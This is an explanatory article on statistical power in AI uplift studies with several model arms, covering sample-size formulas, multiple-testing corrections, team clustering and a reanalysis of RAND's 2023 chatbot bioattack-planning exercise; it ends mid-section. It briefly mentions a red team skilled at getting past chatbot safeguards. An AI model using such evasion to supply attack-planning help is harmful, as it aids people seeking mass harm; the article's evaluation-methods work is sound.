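# Statistical power in AI uplift studies with several model and tool arms

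## What uplift studies measure and what statistical power means

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, relative to a stated alternative. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, give everyone the same task and compare the groups' performance. The effect of access is called uplift, and it can be zero or negative. AI developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, such as a biological or cyber attack. Researchers in education, medicine and software engineering run the same kind of experiment to test whether AI makes people better at ordinary work.

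An arm is a group of participants randomly assigned to the same condition, such as being allowed to use a particular chatbot. The simplest uplift study has one arm with the AI and a control arm without it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical biology study in which one group has a frontier model, the other has only web search, and both attempt the same steps of a protocol. The eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this design, with participants allocated equally to an internet arm and a large language model (LLM) arm.

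### Why there has to be a control arm

Suppose that 40% of the people who use a chatbot finish a hard task. That figure alone doesn't show how much the chatbot helped, because perhaps 38% of them would have finished with a search engine. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift in harmful capability as the advantage a determined user gains over existing documents, search engines and ordinary software. They note that red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely includes such a baseline. It can therefore show that a model will produce dangerous material without showing that the material gives anyone an advantage over existing tools. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the AI to attempt the task alone, to catch cases where the human merely passes on the model's answer. Testing the AI alone requires no participants, so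 it takes none from the study's other arms.

Random assignment matters as much as the control arm. People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't in skill, enthusiasm and the work they do, so comparing the two groups mixes those differences with the effect of the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available.

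Researchers still have to decide what the control arm may use, and this affects the uplift they measure. A model may add a lot for people who would otherwise use a search engine, but little for people who can ask a specialist. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. Some of their control arms had basic internet search, others had alternative software, and others could consult human experts.

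Keeping AI out of the control condition is also getting harder. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. One way around this problem is to compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for eight hours of work on the same programming task. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Because Opus 4.6 serves as the control condition, the pilot does not estimate how much either model helps compared with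 working without AI.

### Why testers want more arms

A two-arm trial tests one model, which may be out of date before the results arrive. Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week biology trial, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that four new frontier models launched during the trial. The Center for Global Development, a think tank on poverty and aid, notes that a trial can take two years or longer from planning to final measurement, by which time the model it tested may no longer be available. The model's age can also affect the result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the mid-2025 models in the biology trial and found consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A model can also change during a study while keeping the same name. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues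 interviewed saw a model refuse more requests after an update, and no longer had access to the earlier version.

People also use models alongside other models and tools. Some of the developers in METR's study ran several AI agents at once. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies vary the factors around the model that might raise uplift, including user training, search and other tools, and software that lets the model carry out many steps by itself. Someone with a serious purpose would presumably use whatever worked, and try a second chatbot when the first was unhelpful.

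An uplift study can test each model or set of tools in its own arm, which shows what each contributes. It can also use a combined-access arm, where participants choose among several models or tools. This is closer to real use, but it does not show which model or tool made the difference.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for a model to answer, so testers can run it again whenever a new model appears. Repeating a human study with a new model means recruiting a new group of people. A university researcher told Paskov and colleagues that when reviewers ask why the team did not try model X or Y, the difficulty is that "It's not a static benchmark that you can just rerun." This is a reason to include several models from the start, and Righetti argues for doing so on grounds of cost. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, most of the expense was fixed, and it is straightforward to give participants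 another model once they are in place. That seems right about money, but if each model has its own arm, participants have to be moved from other arms, which reduces statistical power.

### Errors, power and precision

The running example is a study with 150 participants, 75 in an AI arm and 75 in a control arm. Each participant receives a score for the finished work. The standard deviation describes how widely the scores spread around their average. If scores follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. The effect size is the difference between the two arms' averages, expressed in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10, an AI arm averaging 55 and a control arm averaging 50 give an effect size of 0.5. In the running example, the standard deviation is 1, to keep the arithmetic simple, and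 the true effect is either medium (0.5) or modest (0.25). If these scores also follow a bell curve, the average AI user would score higher than 69% of the control arm with the medium effect and 60% with the modest one.

Random assignment balances skill between arms only on average. In any one study, one arm will have slightly more skilled people, so the averages would differ even if the AI did nothing. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference, and with 75 people per arm it is √(2/75), or about 0.16. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. In a two-sided test, they count differences in either direction, so they can also detect a tool that makes people worse. The difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.32 in the running example.

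A significance test can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real effect, as when the more able half of the participants happens to be given a useless chatbot. The 5% threshold sets this risk, and *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) stresses that sample size does not change it. A false negative is a real effect that the test misses, as when the chatbot helps but the control arm happens to be strong and the observed difference is only 0.2.

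Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when an effect of a stated size is real. For the medium effect in the running example, the expected difference is 0.5 divided by 0.163, or 3.06 standard errors. Gan writes the same quantity as d√(n/2), where d is the effect size and n is the number of people per arm. The expected difference is 1.10 standard errors above the threshold of 1.96. Chance lowers the result by more than that about 14% of the time, so power is about 86%. For the modest effect, the expected difference is only 1.53 standard errors, which is below the threshold. The study detects this effect only when chance raises the result enough to reach the threshold, so power is about 33%.

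The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. In the running example, it is 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.46. A smaller true effect can still produce a significant result, but with a lower probability.

When a study with low power finds a significant effect, it tends to overstate the effect's size. For example, if the true effect is 0.25 and only differences above 0.32 count as significant, every significant result in the AI's favour is too large. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, and Kelly and colleagues cite it as a reason to plan for small effects in a field with few earlier results.

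A confidence interval carries more information than a verdict of significant or not. It is a range of plausible values for the true effect, and a 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In the running example it extends about 0.32 either side of the observed difference. METR's developer studies show how to read one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The interval excludes zero, so the slowdown was significant. In the later study, the developers who returned took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The second estimate is almost as large as the first and is not significant. It would be a mistake to read it as evidence that AI made no difference, since the data fit a large speed-up about as well as they fit none. (METR distrusted the later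 figures anyway, because of the tasks and developers missing from them.)

### How many people a study needs

Many uplift studies record whether each participant succeeded, so the result is a pair of proportions. The spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends on the success rate p, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1 − p). Putting this into the standard sample-size formula that Gan sets out gives the number of people for each arm:

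n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The first factor is therefore 2.8², or 7.84.

Suppose that 20% of the control arm would succeed and the AI raises this to 40%. The variances are 0.16 and 0.24, which add up to 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. So n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4, which rounds up to 79 people per arm. If the AI raises success only to 30%, the variances add up to 0.37, the squared difference falls to 0.01, and the study needs 291 people per arm. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different approximation, which gives 82 and 294.

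Most of that increase comes from squaring the difference. Hickey and colleagues note that halving the effect means quadrupling the sample. This rule is exact, apart from rounding, for average scores with a constant standard deviation, but it is approximate for proportions because their variance changes with the success rate. That is why 291 is about 3.7 times 79 rather than four times.

Power then depends on the size of the effect the study sets out to detect. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for clinical trials, recommends a difference that stakeholders consider realistic or important. Where a field has no benchmarks, Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The running example would have roughly 45% power to detect an effect of 0.3 and a little under 70% for 0.4. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio,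 performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The sample size needed to detect a given ratio still depends on the baseline rate. At 80% power, a rise from 5% to 25% needs about 47 people per arm, while a rise from 1% to 5% needs about 280, though the formula is rough at rates that low.

The usual error rates are open to argument too. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues worry about the opposite error. They would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% for new claims, since early false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Either change adds about two thirds to the sample, as the same formulas show:

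| True effect | People per arm: 80% power, 5% test | 95% power, 5% test | 80% power, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 20% to 40% | 79 | 130 | 134 |
| Success rises from 20% to 30% | 291 | 481 | 493 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 104 | 107 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 252 | 416 | 427 |

These figures assume a single comparison, with no correction for multiple tests, and that all participants finish and follow the rules. If 15% are expected to drop out, a study that needs 79 people per arm has to recruit 93. Cheating in the control arm is harder to compensate for. If a quarter of the control arm in the running example secretly used the same AI and benefited as much as anyone else, the medium effect would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.375, and power would fall from 86% to about 63%.

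Most uplift studies are smaller than the table would suggest. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 of them with their interviewees, including six on biology. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. The sample is not a complete count of uplift studies, since the researchers found many interviewees by referral and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. But it includes studies that a literature search would miss because security or commercial concerns will probably prevent their publication. A study of the median size, with 55 people in each of two arms, would detect a rise in success from 20% to 40% about 65% of the time, and a rise from 20% to 30% less than a quarter of the time.

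## What each added arm costs in power

Suppose the testers in the running example want to test four models instead of one. They still have only 150 participants, so the two groups of 75 become five groups of 30, one control arm and four AI arms. If every model gives the medium uplift of 0.5, the chance of detecting it for any one model falls from 86% to 49%. If the testers also tighten the significance threshold to account for running four tests, the chance falls to 29%.

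### Smaller arms

Let N be the total number of participants and k the number of AI arms. An equal split puts N/(k + 1) people in each arm, counting the control arm. With a standard deviation of 1, the average of n scores has a variance of 1/n, so each arm's average has a variance of (k + 1)/N. A comparison subtracts one average from another. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the difference has a variance of 2(k + 1)/N, and the standard error is its square root:

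SE = √(2(k + 1)/N)

The standard error is √(4/150), or 0.163, with one AI arm and √(10/150), or 0.258, with four. The expected difference of 0.5 is therefore 3.06 standard errors with one AI arm and 1.94 with four. Significance requires 1.96, so a study with four AI arms has about a 50% chance of a significant result.

The first extra arm raises the standard error the most, by 22%, while going from three AI arms to four raises it by 12%.

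Power also falls with smaller arms when the outcome is yes-or-no. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, power is 78% with 75 people per arm and 41% with 30. Paskov and colleagues found a median study size of 110 people. A study of that size with five arms would have 22 people in each and a 38% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5.

Separate studies would have less power because each would need its own control arm. If the testers divided their 150 people among four two-arm studies, each study would have 37 or 38 participants and power of about 33%. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* gives the shared control arm as a main reason for multi-arm designs in medicine. To detect an effect of 0.5 with 80% power, four separate studies need 504 people in total, while one study with a shared control arm needs 315.

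### Stricter thresholds

Each test has a 5% risk of a false positive if its model has no effect. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. For four independent tests it would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With a shared control arm it is about 16%, because the shared control makes the test results correlated, which Dunnett's method (below) takes into account. Whether testers need to bring this rate down to 5% depends on which claims they plan to make, but doing so reduces power.

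The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Testers divide the 5% by the number of tests, so with four AI arms each test has to reach significance at 1.25%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors. This works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false positive can't be larger than the sum of the chances for each test.

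The table gives the results for the running example. "Corrected" means with Bonferroni.

| AI arms | People per arm | Standard error | Power for 0.5: uncorrected | Power for 0.5: corrected | Power for 0.25: uncorrected | Power for 0.25: corrected | Minimum detectable effect: uncorrected | Minimum detectable effect: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.163 | 86% | 86% | 33% | 33% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
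| 2 | 50 | 0.200 | 71% | 60% | 24% | 16% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 37 or 38 | 0.231 | 58% | 41% | 19% | 9% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.258 | 49% | 29% | 16% | 6% | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Smaller arms reduce power more than stricter thresholds do. If the testers could recruit 375 people and keep 75 in each of the five groups, correcting for four tests would lower power from 86% to 71%, a loss of 15 percentage points. Shrinking the groups to 30 without any correction would lower it by 37 points. To get back to 86% with four AI arms and the correction, the study would need 104 people per group, or 520 in total, about three and a half times the original sample.

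With four AI arms and the correction, the minimum detectable effect is 0.86 standard deviations, which is how much a model has to improve scores for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large puts the average AI user above 81% of the control arm.

The four-model study has only a 6% chance of detecting the modest uplift of 0.25 from a given model. The winner's curse is also severe, because an estimate has to exceed 0.64, more than two and a half times the true effect, to be significant after correction.

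These figures all start from a 5% threshold. If testers instead started from the 0.5% threshold that Kelly and colleagues want for new claims and divided it by four, power for the medium effect would be about 10%.

### Holm's and Dunnett's methods

Bonferroni is stricter than it has to be. Two other methods recover some of the lost power while keeping the same 5% limit on the family-wise error rate.

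Holm's method relaxes the significance threshold with each successive test. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model has no effect. Testers order the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, they compare the smallest with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, and they stop at the first one that misses its threshold. Suppose the four p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Under Bonferroni's method, testers compare all of them with 0.0125, so only the first is significant. Under Holm's method, the second is also significant because 0.015 is below 0.0167, but testers stop at 0.030 because the threshold there is 0.025.

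The later, easier thresholds don't raise the overall risk of a false positive above 5%. If three of the four models have no effect, all three are still on the list when the first false positive occurs, so the threshold at that point is 5%/3 or stricter. The total risk across the three is therefore at most 5%.

Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, but how much power it adds depends on the other arms. If there are two AI arms and both models give the medium uplift, power for each is about 66% with Holm, compared with 60% with Bonferroni and 71% with no correction. If only one model gives uplift, Holm adds very little, because the other arm rarely produces the significant result that would relax the threshold.

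Dunnett's method applies when several arms are compared with one control arm, and it accounts for the control arm's sampling error, which these comparisons share. All four models look better than they are if the control arm happens to contain less able people, and worse if it happens to contain more able people. False positives therefore tend to occur together in the same studies, so fewer studies contain any. This is why the uncorrected rate above was 16% rather than 18.5%.

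With arms of equal size, half of the variance in each comparison comes from the control arm, so any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Dunnett calculated the threshold that accounts for this correlation and gives a 5% family-wise error rate. For four AI arms it is 2.44 standard errors, compared with Bonferroni's 2.50.

This raises power for the medium effect from 29% to 31%. The gain has no downside, but a small study would still be underpowered. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* works through a larger example with two treatments and 90% power for each. The trial needs 702 people without a correction and 816 with Dunnett's. The same calculation gives about 830 with Bonferroni.

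Medical researchers seldom use Dunnett's correction when planning sample sizes. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* (Lee, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 British trials with three or more groups. Of the 34 that enlarged their planned sample to allow for several comparisons, 24 used Bonferroni and three used Dunnett. These trials could also accommodate the larger sample much more easily than most uplift studies can, because their median target was 642 participants and 86 of the 97 had only three groups.

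### A larger control arm

All k comparisons use the control arm, so adding a person to it improves every comparison, while adding a person to an AI arm improves only one. It therefore makes sense to give the control arm more than an equal share of participants.

Let c be the share of participants in the control arm, with the rest split equally among the AI arms. The variance of each comparison is then:

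Variance = (1/N) × [1/c + k/(1 − c)]

The first term falls as the control arm grows, and the second rises as the AI arms shrink. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where 1/c² equals k/(1 − c)². Taking square roots gives (1 − c)/c = √k, and so:

c = 1/(1 + √k)

With k AI arms, the control arm should be √k times as large as each AI arm. Chandereng, Wei and Chappell (2018) derive this rule in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials*. Dunnett had found it earlier, but without a closed formula.

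With four AI arms, the control arm should be twice the size of the others, with 50 people in the control arm and 25 in each AI arm. Compared with an equal split, this moves five people from each AI arm to the control arm. The standard error falls from 0.258 to 0.245, or about 5%, and power for the medium effect rises from 49% to 53% without a correction and from 29% to 32% with Bonferroni. Recruiting 17 more participants and keeping the equal split would give the same improvement. With two AI arms, the best split is 62 people in the control arm and 44 in each AI arm, which reduces the standard error by less than 2%.

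The larger control arm slightly reduces the advantage of Dunnett's method, because a bigger control group adds less shared chance variation to the comparisons. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) gives the correlation between comparisons as A/(A + 1), where A is the size of each treatment arm divided by the size of the control arm. The correlation is a third in the 50-and-25 split, compared with a half with equal arms.

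The square-root rule also assumes that scores vary equally in every arm, and in uplift studies they may not. Chandereng and colleagues give a more general formula, in which arms with more varied outcomes get more people. Suppose that 5% of the control arm succeeds at a hard task and each of four models raises this to 25%. Because almost everyone in the control arm fails, the standard deviation there is only 0.22, against 0.43 in the AI arms. The best share for the control arm is then 20%, or 30 people out of 150, the same as for each AI arm. In a study like this, enlarging the control arm, as is usually advised, would make the comparisons less precise.

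Testers often don't know in advance how much outcomes will vary. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) covers experiments that run a small first wave to estimate this. If the first wave gives no reason to treat one arm's outcomes as more variable than another's, the paper's method defaults to the square-root rule.

The square-root rule could also make recruitment harder, because it would put a third of the participants in the arm without AI instead of a fifth. According to *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, people tend to be more willing to join a trial when they have a better chance of getting the new treatment. METR's developers were already holding back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. A 5% improvement in precision may not justify making recruitment harder.

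### Comparing the models with each other

Testers who include several models usually want to know which one gives the most uplift. With arms of equal size, a comparison between two models has the same standard error as a comparison between a model and the control arm, but the difference to detect is usually smaller. If one model gives uplift of 0.5 and another gives 0.25, the difference between them is only 0.25. With 30 people per arm, the study has a 16% chance of detecting that difference, even with no correction for multiple comparisons. To have an 80% chance, it would need 252 people in each of those two arms.

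The study can't reliably rank the two models correctly either. With 30 people in each arm, there is about a 17% chance that the weaker model appears better.

Comparing the models with each other also adds comparisons to correct for. Four models form six pairs, and the four comparisons with the control arm bring the total to ten. *A multi-arm multi-stage design for trials with all pairwise testing* (2025) considers six separate trials, one for each pair, as an alternative to a single trial of four treatments, and sets the threshold in each at 0.85% to keep the total false-positive rate at 5%. With the ten comparisons in the running example, Bonferroni would require a threshold of 0.5% for each, and power to detect the medium effect against the control arm would fall from 29% to 19%. Enlarging the control arm takes people from the model arms, so in the 50-and-25 split the standard error for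 a comparison between two models is about 10% higher than with equal arms.

Checking which models beat the control arm is not a reliable way to compare the models with each other. Suppose a study with two AI arms of 50 finds uplift of 0.45 for model A and 0.30 for model B. The standard error is 0.2, so A's result is significant and B's is not. But the difference between them is only 0.15, which is less than one standard error, so the study provides almost no evidence about which model is better.

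### Power for one arm, for any arm and for all arms

So far, power has meant the chance of detecting the effect of one given model, which statisticians call pairwise or marginal power. A study with several arms also has disjunctive power, the probability of a significant result for at least one effective model, and conjunctive power, the probability of significant results for every effective model.

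With several treatments, the chance of detecting at least one effect can be much higher than the chance of detecting all of them. For a trial with two treatments and 90% power for each, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues calculate these chances as 96.8% and 83.3%. If the treatments did not share a control arm, the figures would be 99% and 81%. Sharing brings them closer together because a control arm that does unusually well or badly by chance shifts both comparisons in the same direction.

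From this example it looks as though an extra arm makes it easier to find something. But the calculation keeps the size of each arm the same, so the second treatment brings more participants with it. In the running example the total stays at 150. If every model gives uplift of 0.5, the three kinds of power are as follows:

| AI arms | Given model: uncorrected | At least one: uncorrected | All: uncorrected | Given model: corrected | At least one: corrected | All: corrected |
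|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 71% | 85% | 56% | 60% | 76% | 44% |
| 3 | 58% | 82% | 33% | 41% | 66% | 17% |
| 4 | 49% | 79% | 19% | 29% | 57% | 7% |

All three measures of power fall as the number of arms rises. The chance of finding at least one effect falls least, but testers who already expect every model to work equally well would do better to test only one. The chance of finding all four effects is 19% at best, so a study this small will very likely give a mix of significant and nonsignificant results even when the models are identical. In that case, the differences between the results are due to chance.

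With the modest effect and no correction, going from one AI arm to four raises the probability of at least one significant result from 33% to 38%, but halves the probability for any given model.

In a more important case, the models differ and nobody knows which one works. Suppose one model out of four gives uplift of 0.5 and the others give none. A two-arm study of a model picked at random has a one-in-four chance of testing the right model and, if it does, an 86% chance of detecting the effect, or 22% overall. A study of all four has a 49% chance of detecting it, or 29% with a Bonferroni correction. The extra arms are worth having because they reduce the risk of testing the wrong model.

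The right kind of power depends on the decision. A government that wants to know whether any available model helps with a dangerous task needs a high chance of detecting at least one effect. A developer deciding about its own model needs power for that arm, regardless of the results in the others. *A Preplanned Multi‐Stage Platform Trial for Discovering Multiple Superior Treatments* makes the same point about drug trials in which the treatments come from different companies. Testers who want to report on each of four models separately need all four results to be reliable, which requires the most participants.

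"80% power" is therefore ambiguous in a study with several arms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, calls for reports to be clear about what an uplift study does and doesn't have the power to show. For a study with several models, that should include which of the three kinds of power the authors calculated. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* describes a free tool that finds the sample size needed for each kind.

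### When participants work in teams

These calculations all treat participants as independent, but participants sometimes work in teams, either because the task calls for it or because people who share a room would swap advice anyway. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that such spillovers are a particular risk in classrooms, labs and workplaces. Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of random assignment to match how participants affect each other, which can mean assigning whole teams to an arm.

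Teammates tend to get similar results, so a second member of a team adds less information than a second independent person would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between teams rather than within them. At 0, teammates are no more alike than people on different teams, and at 1, all members of a team get the same score.

For a team of m people whose scores each have a variance of 1, the variance of the team's average is [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. For m unrelated people it would be 1/m. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

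Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent participants. With teams of three and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so 150 participants are equivalent to about 94 independent ones. With one AI arm, power for the medium effect falls from 86% to 68%. With four AI arms, each group has only ten teams, and power is 33% without a correction and 17% with Bonferroni. These figures are slightly too high, because a proper test with so few teams uses a somewhat higher threshold.

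If the testers ignore the teams and analyse the 150 people as individuals, their standard error is too small by a factor of √1.6. This raises the false positive rate for a single test from 5% to about 12%.

The assumed correlation of 0.3 is high compared with education research. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 when researchers assign whole teaching programmes or clinical sites, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. A higher figure seems reasonable for teams, because three people working together on a protocol share their mistakes, while students in a seminar mostly do their own work. With a correlation of 0.1, the 150 participants would give the same power as 125 independent participants. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to publish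 the correlations they find, which would let later studies use measured values instead of assumed ones.

Recruiting more teams adds much more power than recruiting more people for each team. If teammates' outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, a team of three provides as much information as 1.9 independent people, and a team of ten provides as much as 2.7. However large the team, the equivalent is never more than 3.3 independent people.

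AI access could also change the correlation. Teams that all follow the same chatbot might produce more uniform work than teams that develop their own approaches, or the chatbot might help some teams a lot and mislead others. Wani and Singh (2026) show in *Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials* that assigning an equal number of teams to each arm can be inefficient when correlations or team sizes differ between arms. However, the best allocation for one guess about the effects can put most or all of the teams in a few arms, and it performs badly if the guess is wrong. They therefore recommend the allocation with the best worst-case performance. Their allocations are designed for a single test of whether the arms differ at all, so they do not carry over directly to a study that compares each model with a control arm.

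In some studies, each team submits a single product, such as a plan or a working program, and receives one score. The sample size is then the number of teams, so the 150 participants in teams of three give a sample of 50. If team scores vary as much as individual scores do, power to detect the medium effect is 42% with one AI arm and 20% with four, or 8% with four and a Bonferroni correction.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, gives the sample of one 2024 biology exercise as 15 cells, meaning 15 red teams. Counting people instead of teams would make the sample look three times as large as it is. The exercise compared teams using a language model and the web with teams using only the web, and found no significant uplift. With 15 teams split as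 evenly as possible between two arms, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.45 standard deviations.

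## Trials that gave each model its own arm

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise with 15 teams that tested two chatbots from the summer of 2023 in separate arms. Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of the two chatbots, labeled LLM A and LLM B.

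The main comparison used 12 teams. Each of the four scenarios had one internet-only team, one team with model A and one with model B, so each arm had four teams. RAND added three more teams, all with a chatbot and all working on the third scenario, to see how much the members' backgrounds mattered. Only four of the 15 teams therefore worked without a chatbot. The minimum detectable effect of 1.45 standard deviations given above assumed an even split, so it is too low.

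### What RAND's 12 teams could detect

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. RAND multiplied each plan's biology and operations scores and took the square root, which penalises a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. These were the results for the 12 main teams:

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
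| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than internet-only teams, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.25). Mouton and colleagues do not give confidence intervals, but the scores in the table are enough to calculate them. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 points worse to 2.0 points better for LLM A, and from 1.6 points worse to 0.5 points better for LLM B. The LLM A interval covers nearly four points on a scale with an eight-point range.

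RAND's main result combines the two chatbots. The eight teams that had either chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than the four that had neither, and the interval ran from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

The researchers write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the threshold for significance, so the power to detect a true effect of that size would be only about 50%. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for 80% power.

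They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. By the same calculation, ten times as many teams would give power of only about one third. Reaching 80% power would take about 33 times as many, or nearly 400 teams and 1,200 people.

The comparisons for each chatbot separately had even less power. Each included only eight teams, so the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 2.45. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.4 standard deviations, or 2.1 points on RAND's scale. Correcting for two comparisons raises it to about 2.8 standard deviations, or 2.5 points.

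Testing one chatbot instead of two would have increased statistical power, but not enough. With six teams in each of two arms, the minimum detectable effect would have been 1.8 standard deviations. If a chatbot improved plans by one point, that design would have had a 43% chance of detecting it, compared with 27% for the design RAND used, or 17% after correction.

The differences between teams were much larger than any difference between the arms. The three extra teams worked on the same scenario and all had a chatbot, but their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. The highest score came from a team with experience of getting past chatbots' safeguards. Judging by its chat logs, careful reading of the scientific literature seemed to explain the score better than the chatbot did. That team also finished late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered other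 plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Using more judges makes each plan's score more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the variation between teams.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of 2023 chatbots. The comparison between arms only weakly supports this, because the data are also compatible with a fairly large benefit. The scores themselves are better evidence, since none of the 15 plans reached 7, where the satisfactory range begins on the experts' scale. The chat logs also contained nothing that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. Walsh (2024), writing about the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that its limitations were too extensive for definitive conclusions and that it was more useful as a guide to future research.

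### The smallest p-value that a few teams can give

A permutation test shows another problem with very small arms. Suppose four teams with a chatbot are compared with four without, and the chatbot makes no difference. Each team would then have got the same score in either arm. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight teams get the chatbot, and random assignment makes them all equally likely. The p-value is the share of those 70 assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

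The strongest possible result in the chatbot's favor is that every chatbot team beats every internet-only team. Only one of the 70 ways to divide the teams between the two groups gives that result, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. A two-sided test also counts the division in which every chatbot team loses to every internet-only team, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

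With two chatbots to test, the Bonferroni threshold is 2.5% for each. A one-sided test can meet it only if the groups separate perfectly, because the next most extreme division gives a p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%. A two-sided test can't meet it, however good the chatbot is.

Perfect separation is rare unless the effect is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, it occurs about 5% of the time with a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations and about half the time with an effect of two standard deviations. The effect would have to be about 2.9 standard deviations for it to occur 80% of the time.

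RAND's scenarios differed in difficulty, and each had one team per arm, so a fair test should swap labels only between teams that worked on the same scenario. A comparison of one chatbot with the internet allows two arrangements in each of the four scenarios, or 2⁴ = 16 in total. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/16 (6.3%) one-sided and 2/16 (12.5%) two-sided. Even if the chatbot teams had outscored the internet teams by the widest possible margin in all four scenarios, the result would not have been significant at the 5% level.

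For LLM B, six of the 16 arrangements give a difference, in either direction, at least as large as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 0.375. RAND's t-test gave 0.25. A t-test has no minimum p-value, but it assumes scores follow a bell curve, and four scores per arm are too few to check that.

A few more teams remove the problem, as the table shows for a comparison between one model and the control arm:

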